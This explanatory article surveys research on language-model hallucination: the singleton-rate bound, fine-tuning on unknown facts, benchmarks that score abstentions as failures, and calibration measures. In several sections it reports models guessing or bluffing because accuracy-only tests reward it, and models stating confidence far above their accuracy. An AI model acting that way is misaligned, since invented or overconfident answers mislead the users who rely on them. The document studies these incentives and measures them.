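If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion examples, the bound's two correction terms each subtract about half a percentage point, leaving 19%. With a million examples, the second correction grows to 12 points and the guaranteed error rate falls below 8%, and with ten thousand the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

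The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose the text mentions 200 people's birthdays once each and another 80 people's ten times each. That makes 1,000 mentions and a singleton rate of 20%, although 71% of the people appear only once. The predicted errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text. The singletons only indicate how many such people to expect, and the model may have memorized those 200 birthdays perfectly.

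Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. They describe a simple model that memorizes every answer in the text. For questions the text doesn't answer, it outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as the text and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate.

That construction also shows why adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often people say they don't know a birthday, which depends on what those people knew. To avoid errors, it would have to output "I don't know" whenever it lacked the answer itself.

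An earlier version of the result, by Kalai and Vempala, showed that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus a term for miscalibration. It did not cover prompts or abstentions. As an example, they supposed that half of all posts about who ate what and where might state facts that appear only once, which would make about half of a model's statements of this kind false. Like the 20% for birthdays, that figure is an illustration, not a count from a real training set.

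### Errors with other causes

Capital cities appear repeatedly in the training text, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound predicts no errors. Models do rarely get them wrong. Models also make few spelling and grammar errors, because spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn without having seen every sentence.

The singleton rate is less useful for explaining invented book and article titles. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles should appear several times, on home pages, in catalogs and in other people's references. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but it means that singletons can't explain all hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles, and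 Kalai and colleagues remark that a database filled from the same text would be more reliable.

A model can make errors because it represents its input poorly, even when the question requires no rare fact. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

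The classification argument also applies when no setting of a model's parameters would let it separate valid answers from errors. Such a model must also write errors. A trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two, is a clear example. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Avoiding these errors requires a better model, since more training text would not help.

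So a user can't tell from the theory alone what caused a false statement, and the remedy depends on the cause. A model that doesn't know a birthday needs a source or should admit that it doesn't know, while a model that miscounts letters needs a better method.

### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes training text without errors. Real text contains many, and models repeat some of them. The theorem gives a minimum, and false text should generally add errors to those it predicts.

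It also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as appear in the training text, in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. That is plausible for odd questions, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, because a model may give the answer to a more familiar riddle. But if users ask mostly about celebrities while the text is full of obituaries of private citizens, the model will make fewer errors for its users than the singleton rate suggests.

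The third assumption is that there is only one way to state each fact. Real text can give a birthday in dozens of ways, and Kalai and colleagues again expect this to increase errors. It also makes the singleton rate hard to measure, because counting exact wordings would record one fact mentioned five times in different words as five singletons.

Experimenters can avoid these difficulties by making up the training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, to train simple models that predict each item from only the one before it. They varied how often records repeated. As the share of facts appearing only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records that the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. The second increase was only about half as large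 as the first, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

They then fine-tuned four larger models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. They also reduced hallucinations by deliberately damaging calibration. With T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40% without worsening the model's recall of facts when prompted. This supports the theory's claim that calibration comes with errors. With the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

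These tests are encouraging but limited. The models are tiny by current standards, and the exact relation between the three quantities changed with the model and the data. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so its test of the theory was not fully independent.

The argument depends most on the assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern, so that an unseen true statement looks just like an unseen false one. That assumption suits birthdays but not science, where known results make some guesses much better than others. *Innovation* (2026) proves a related result: if the training text leaves out any true statements, a calibrated model must sometimes produce statements it has never seen, which may be true or false.

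In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption for a group of promising candidates. If the known facts make each candidate 50% likely to be true, a model that proposes candidates should make one discovery for every falsehood. At 10%, it should make one discovery for every nine falsehoods. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. A developer who removed rare facts to make a model more accurate might therefore also cause it to make fewer discoveries.

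### Models after further training, and models with search

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. OpenAI points out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed list of questions and answers, used a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem still applies to such a program, but δ is so large that the theorem no longer guarantees any errors.

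A model could answer the 80% of birthday questions covered by its text and abstain on the rest. For the uncovered 20%, it would put all its probability on "I don't know", where the text has a date. That makes δ equal to 20%, and subtracting it from a singleton rate of 20% leaves zero. This model is terrible at next-word prediction because it gives the true date no probability in a fifth of cases, but it is close to ideal for somebody who wants accurate answers. Developers can move a model in this direction after pretraining, when they no longer have to minimize the cross-entropy loss on ordinary text.

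But poor calibration does not by itself make a model truthful. A model that gave July 3 as everybody's birthday would also have a large δ, and it would almost always be wrong. The theorem shows that a model has to be poorly calibrated in this sense to avoid such errors, but it doesn't show how to avoid them or whether a given method of further training will succeed.

Search also changes the calculation. A model that can look up an obituary doesn't have to rely on its training text for the date, so the singleton rate of that text does not predict its errors. OpenAI says that its general analysis extends to models with search, which is true of the inequality between writing and judging. But the figure of 20% for birthdays applies only when the model has no other source. When a search finds nothing, the model still lacks the date, and whether it guesses depends on what its later training and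 the tests used to select it have rewarded.

### Learning to answer from people who know more

Supervised fine-tuning could teach a model to abstain, but it could also teach it to guess. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in a 2023 talk that training a model to imitate answers it has no basis for teaches it to make things up. Suppose a contractor who knows a town well writes an example answer saying that it lies in Hubbard County. If that fact wasn't in the model's earlier training, the example can't teach it how to work out where towns are. The model may instead learn to name a county whenever it is asked such a question.

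Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

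The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Performance on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If training stopped there, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had become worse at answering other questions. When the training set consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training set. For example, training on where places are made the model worse at answering who founded a company.

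Across all the runs, the relation was close to linear. Test accuracy was about 0.8 percentage points lower for each tenth of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and about 0.7 points higher for each tenth that consisted of known facts.

In another run, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half unknown facts and replaced the answers in that half with "I don't know". The figures below are calculated from their reported accuracy and share of questions answered.

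| Training answers for unknown facts | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | Early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Training the model to admit ignorance, instead of training it on true answers it didn't know, cut the error rate by more than half but lowered benchmark accuracy by 4 to 7 points. A developer who looked only at benchmark accuracy would therefore choose to train on the true answers, even though this produces more errors.

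The experiment used a single model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models. Accuracy on facts the model already knew, and that were not in the training set, peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, there was no such fall.

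They doubt Schulman's explanation, however. If the model were learning a general habit of answering without grounds, any unknown facts should do the same damage. To test this, they invented facts about places with realistic names, such as Bergadena, and places named with random codes. Learning facts like "Bergadena is in Greece" led to errors about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew with the number of such facts. Learning even a million facts about the places with random codes did almost no damage. This suggests that new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. A penalty for drifting from the model's earlier predictions reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well.

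This is good evidence that forgetting caused most of the decline, but it doesn't refute Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model had once answered correctly. Schulman's argument also concerns whether a model makes something up or abstains when it never learned the answer, and the evidence on that is more favorable to him. In the run with "I don't know", changing the training answers changed how the model responded to new questions. A 2024 study by Kang and others likewise found that a fine-tuned model's replies to unfamiliar questions mimic the replies to unfamiliar questions in its training examples. However, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts, which looks more like interference than a habit of guessing.

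Both explanations give developers a reason to match the example answers to what the model already knows. Meta did so when it trained Llama 3, according to Gekhman and colleagues. A developer can find out what a model knows by asking it repeatedly, but this takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues had to run the model more than 15 million times for one set of short factual questions, and they had no ready way to do the same for long answers, which may contain dozens of facts.

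## How benchmark scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks count "I don't know" as a failure, so a developer who trains a model to say it usually lowers the model's test scores.

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong and would have scored zero on a typical benchmark, the same score as a chatbot that asked the user where the letters came from.

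Guessing raises a model's benchmark accuracy because some guesses are right. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 55 right and 45 wrong. Model B answers 60, gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. Model A has the higher benchmark accuracy, 55% to 50%. If the scoring subtracts a point for each wrong answer, A's score drops to 10 and B's to 40.

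A smaller penalty would also put B ahead. A has 5 more right answers than B and 35 more wrong ones, so B scores higher if the penalty for each wrong answer is more than a seventh of a point.

### When a guess is worth making

Let p be the chance that an answer is right. A correct answer earns one point, an error loses L points, and an abstention scores zero. On average, answering then earns

p − (1 − p) × L

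which is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the *correctness threshold*. If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A penalty of one-seventh of a point lowers it to 12.5%. If the models did equally well on the 60 questions that B answered, A was also right on 12.5% of its 40 extra answers.

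When the penalty L for a wrong answer is zero, the threshold is also zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that the same holds for every test that marks answers right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

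A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, just as with a penalty of 3 for errors. Subtracting 0.75 from every score and dividing by 0.25 converts this scale to the one with the penalty, so both rank models in the same order.

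More knowledge would make models guess less often, but it would not remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI points out that models cannot find the answers to some real questions, for example because the information was never published. On an accuracy test, a guess is still the best reply to such a question.

### Which benchmarks give credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common this kind of scoring is. Eight came from two collections, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know".

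The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4. A grader could easily give "I don't know" a 3 or 4, so guessing may still lead to a higher score.

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with ten options and no way to abstain, so a model that picks at random gets about 10% of the questions right. SWE-bench runs tests on the model's changes to software, and a model that submits a broken change gets the same zero as one that reports it could not find the fault. Several benchmarks use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which rewards bluffing even more.

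Humanity's Last Exam also reports how far models' stated confidence differs from their accuracy, but this figure does not measure hallucination. A model that gave a false answer to every question and stated 0% confidence each time would get a perfect score.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". In one question from a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model must say who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But few people look at hundreds of results, and the short lists developers quote are mostly accuracy tests.

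### An experiment with a consistency check

The same researchers then tested whether ordinary scoring discourages a simple way of reducing hallucinations. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, one of which asks for the years when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president.

Each model answered every question twice, independently. The researchers then showed the same model both answers and asked whether the answers agreed. They kept the first answer if the two agreed and otherwise replaced it with "I don't know". The idea is that a model that has learned a fact will tend to repeat it, while guesses vary, like the three titles a chatbot gave for Kalai's dissertation.

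The table gives the results without and with the check. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores. The last column comes from a second round, in which the questions included the researchers' scoring rules.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with a stated one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 46, 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 18, 30 |
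| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 22, 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 14, 17 |

The check lowered GPT-5's error rate by 30 percentage points and its accuracy by 7. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most accuracy for each error it avoided, with accuracy falling 10 points and errors falling 19. All four models scored worse on accuracy alone. If a correct answer earns one point, the check would improve even Gemini's score when each error loses a little over half a point.

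Kalai and colleagues call a question an *open rubric* if it tells the model how errors and abstentions will be scored. In the second round, they added a sentence offering partial credit for abstaining, equivalent to an error penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. The check now raised every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, accuracy rose by one or two points.

This result is a little less impressive than it sounds. When the stated penalty was zero, the researchers replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so there was no reason for accuracy to fall. Penalizing errors was also enough to make the check look good, even without stating the rubric. When the researchers applied a one-point penalty without telling the models, the check still raised all four scores, by between 7 and 23 points.

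Without the check, telling the models about the one-point penalty did change how they behaved. Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 18. So some of the wrong answers on ordinary tests come from models that could have declined to answer if the question had given them a reason to.

The four models generally abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but they were still badly overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

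The experiment doesn't rank the four companies' models, because the researchers used default settings and didn't account for cost. The check takes a lot of computation because it needs two answers and a comparison for every question. It can't catch a mistake the model makes both times, which is probably why some errors remained.

### How scores affect the model people use

OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They contribute to them by influencing developers' decisions. Kalai and colleagues argue that these decisions include which data, training methods and architecture to use and which model to release. A tendency to guess could build up over many such decisions without anyone wanting it.

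Adding one good test of hallucination may not help. Suppose a developer averages ten tests, and the consistency check changes the model's answers on each as it changed GPT-5's answers on SimpleQA. The model loses 7 points on each of the nine tests that measure only accuracy and gains 23 on the one that deducts a point for each wrong answer. The average falls by 4 points, so the check looks like a bad idea. Almost a quarter of the tests would have to penalize errors for the developer to break even. This is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding separate ones.

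Companies also advertise these scores. Google's published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro included several of the accuracy tests in the audit, and OpenAI has reported results on many of the same tests. SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but companies often quote only its accuracy figure, contrary to its creators' intent. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

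The argument shows that developers have an incentive to prefer models that guess, but not how often they act on it. The researchers don't document a company rejecting a more reliable model because its accuracy was lower. OpenAI did the opposite at least once when it released GPT-5-mini, which answered 26% of SimpleQA questions wrong, even though the older o4-mini, which answered 75% wrong, had slightly higher accuracy.

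When Kalai and colleagues reran the test, the older o4-mini again got more questions right than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%. But when they added an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The earlier gap arose because o4-mini guessed more often. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini made nearly ten additional errors for every additional correct answer.

### Targets and scores in late 2026

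The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, who cite this version, call the ranking vague. It fits any penalty above zero for a wrong answer, so it could justify answering at 5% confidence or abstaining at 95%.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) also asks its models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence by default, and to clarify uncertainty when needed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions that rest on false premises. OpenAI has to test separately whether its models meet these aims. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a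 set of tests for this purpose and call the Spec a "north star".

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, uses a "net score" that adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues think this threshold is better than the usual one of zero but doesn't suit every situation.

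*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, works in much the same way. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero at launch, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 13. The other 36 would have scored at least as well by refusing every question.

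Models have since improved a great deal. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, in an earlier 2026 listing from Artificial Analysis. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. For the harder version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 9%.

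Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. It is easy to mistake for the error rate. In the example of 100 questions, model A has a hallucination rate of 100% and model B a rate of 20%. For Fable 5.2, the figures above give about 57%. The model answers only one question in eight wrongly, but more than half of its replies that aren't correct are wrong answers.

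Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. Its net score is at most 64, because three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places with 67, 65 and 64. Its accuracy therefore can't be much above 65%, and it must leave at least about a third of the questions without a full answer.

Which of the two is more reliable depends on how much an error matters. If Gemini's accuracy really is 65%, so that it gets about 1.4% of the questions wrong, Fable scores higher with a penalty of 1 point per error, and Gemini moves ahead once the penalty reaches about 1.3 points. With a penalty of 3 points, Gemini would score about 61 and Fable 43, if neither changed its answers. Fable might be a reasonable choice for someone preparing for a pub quiz, but someone checking drug interactions might prefer Gemini.

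A model with little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has a rate of 8%. OpenAI's explanation is that it may be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to judge whether it has enough to answer.

On other benchmarks, a mistake still usually scores zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a composite index that includes tests of work with documents, software and business tools. On one of them, GDP.pdf, an answer must meet every criterion to pass. A reply that meets most of them and admits that one figure is missing can therefore score the same as a reply that invents the figure. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks one of the rules it was given loses all credit for that task, but it can't score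 lower than a model that did nothing.

A 120-task benchmark of legal work from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, is stricter about false statements. Its latest version compares each finished document with the sources supplied for the task and gives no credit to any document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets all the other requirements. This removes the advantage of padding good work with invented details, though it doesn't reward a model for abstaining.

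### Objections to stating the penalty

Users almost never say how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary questions, with no scoring rule attached, are closer to how people use chatbots. They contrast inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the weight limit of an elevator, which a person immediately sees is worse. An open rubric puts the penalty for errors in the question, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognize how serious an error would be.

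A business could get around this by putting a confidence threshold in the hidden instructions that accompany its customers' questions. A pharmacy might set it at 95%. A general chatbot can't rely on one number, because the same person may ask about a pasta recipe and then a drug dose. Benchmarks could instead attach a different unstated penalty to each question to test whether the model adjusts, but somebody would have to decide how harmful each error is, and benchmark owners may well find that harder to agree on than the right answers.

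Scoring only three outcomes also leaves out many of the hedged answers a careful person would give. "Probably 1648, but check" is more useful than "I don't know" if the date is right, and less harmful than a flat assertion if it is wrong. Under a simple penalty, it scores the same as a flat assertion in both cases. Kalai and colleagues chose the three categories for simplicity and would like future tests to handle hedges as well.

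A commercial objection is that users might leave a chatbot that keeps declining to answer. The threshold formula can take this into account. If an abstention costs c points because it annoys the user, answering is better when

p > (L − c) / (1 + L)

If an error loses 3 points and an abstention loses half a point, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 75% to 62.5%. The annoyance an abstention causes is a reason to abstain less often, but it justifies constant guessing only if an abstention is as bad as an error.

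To the company, an abstention may look almost as bad as an error, because users see every abstention but miss many errors. If they notice only one error in five, the average penalty that reaches the company through complaints and cancellations falls from 3 points per error to 0.6. The penalty for an abstention is still half a point, so the confidence threshold for answering that seems best for the business drops to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company responding sensibly to its customers' behavior could still end up with a model that guesses far more than those customers would want.

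The effect of abstention on users is hard to predict from benchmark figures. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA, a rate users would not accept in daily use, but SimpleQA consists of obscure questions. About a fifth of the prompts that Miroyan and colleagues collected from a search leaderboard asked for a simple fact. A model that declined one in ten of those would decline about 2% of all prompts, and a chatbot with web search could look up some of the answers instead. A company could measure how users react to the remaining abstentions by giving two groups the same model with different confidence thresholds for answering and following them for several months, long enough for some of the errors to be discovered.

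Changing the main benchmarks also requires many people to coordinate. A benchmark owner who adds a penalty for errors makes new results hard to compare with old ones, and a developer whose model scores badly can cite a different benchmark. Artificial Analysis has shown that a benchmark can stay popular after a revision that lowers most scores, but it controls its own index and had penalized errors from the start.

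Developers could make some progress without waiting for benchmark owners. They can add a scoring rule to existing questions in their internal tests, as Kalai and colleagues did with SimpleQA. They could also publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for every benchmark that allows a model to abstain, so that a hospital and a quiz writer could each apply their own penalty for wrong answers to the same results.

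## How well models' confidence tracks their correctness

A rule such as "answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right" works only if the model's confidence is reliable. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence each, and six are right. If a right answer adds 1 point and an error subtracts 3, the model loses 6 points overall, even though its confidence in every answer was above the threshold.

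### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total. In the example, all ten answers fall into one bin with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60, so the calibration error is 0.30. If the model's confidence had been 0.60 for each answer, the error would have been zero.

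The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)² across all answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. If a model gets six of ten answers right and gives 90% confidence for all of them, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.33. At 60% confidence, they add 0.16 and 0.36, for an average of 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.30 gap between 90% confidence and 60% accuracy. The remaining 0.24 comes from giving right and wrong answers the same confidence. A model that gave 100% confidence for the six right answers and 0% for the other four would score zero on both measures.

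A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example it is 0.5, the value for random guessing, whether the model's confidence is 90% or 60%.

### Calibration without knowledge

A model that picks at random among four options and assigns each answer 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score of 0.19 is better than that of a model that gets 60% of answers right and assigns each one 60% confidence.

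In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to state its confidence. Its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, but its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model was still wrong almost two-thirds of the time, though users could now tell from its stated confidence that it was probably wrong. This fits OpenAI's remark that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

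Good calibration also doesn't prove that a model has assessed its own knowledge. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) points out that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs.

### Word probabilities

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in at least four ways, and the results often differ. The oldest uses the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. This is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

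*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, was one of the early papers to find that the probabilities models assign to their answers are often well calibrated. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but lost that calibration after reinforcement learning. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of word probabilities in Llama-70B too.

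Word probabilities are harder to interpret when the answer is a sentence. A model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so each has a low probability even if the model almost always names Paris. Calibration at the level of words also doesn't guarantee sensible text. Kalai and Vempala note that trigram models are naturally calibrated in this sense but mostly write gibberish.

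Word probabilities are harder to use as a measure of confidence in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. A model that has just written "therefore the answer should be: C" will give the letter C a very high probability, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) warn of this bias in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they asked models to reason step by step and compared word probabilities with correctness for three chat models. They could not get usable probabilities for OpenAI's o3 or the DeepSeek models. Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat the GPT-4 comparison on many reasoning models and usually have to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage instead.

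### Stated percentages

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to answer questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

The size of the gap depended on how hard the questions were. Models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers told models a person's sex and age and asked them to guess the age at which that person would die. The models also stated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers took the real probabilities from US government life tables.

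For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, but their accuracy was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their stated confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. It arises whenever confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, so a test with more easy questions would have produced an average gap smaller than nine points.

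On this task, the five models marketed as reasoning models were far better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, gave an average confidence of 79.8% when its chance of being right was 53.0%. The reasoning models also gave more precise figures, choosing a multiple of 5% in 61.1% of cases, compared with 91.4% for the chat models.

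Some of the chat models were older or smaller, which may explain part of the difference. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, pairing six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base. The reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The table shows three pairs on two sets of factual questions, with the ordinary model's figure first.

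| Models | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 64.0%, 57.0% | 0.246, 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 51.1%, 45.2% | 0.302, 0.288 |

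On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models were less accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts but better calibrated, so greater accuracy can't explain the better calibration. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the way reasoning models consider alternatives and revisit earlier steps. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on and got worse when the researchers removed these behaviors from the text. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped much less.

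Reasoning has not eliminated overconfidence. A calibration error of about 0.2 on the harder questions is still large, and R1-Distill-Qwen rarely reported confidence below 55%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) still treats overconfidence as a problem that reasoning models need further training to correct.

Obscure facts are especially difficult. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and things. Without special instructions, 53% of the model's answers were wrong. When the researchers asked for its confidence, its calibration error was 0.172. Adding a scoring rule and a few principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence, reduced this to 0.104, so part of the error depended on how the researchers asked.

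In *Just Ask for Calibration*, models' stated percentages were often better calibrated than their word probabilities. Michael and colleagues found the same, by a small margin, for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, but Zong and colleagues found the opposite for the smaller Llama 3 8B.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, in whatever words, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. Grouping answers by meaning avoids dividing probability among different wordings of the same answer.

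In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used this method in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. They collected 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common answer was right. Nearly all base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

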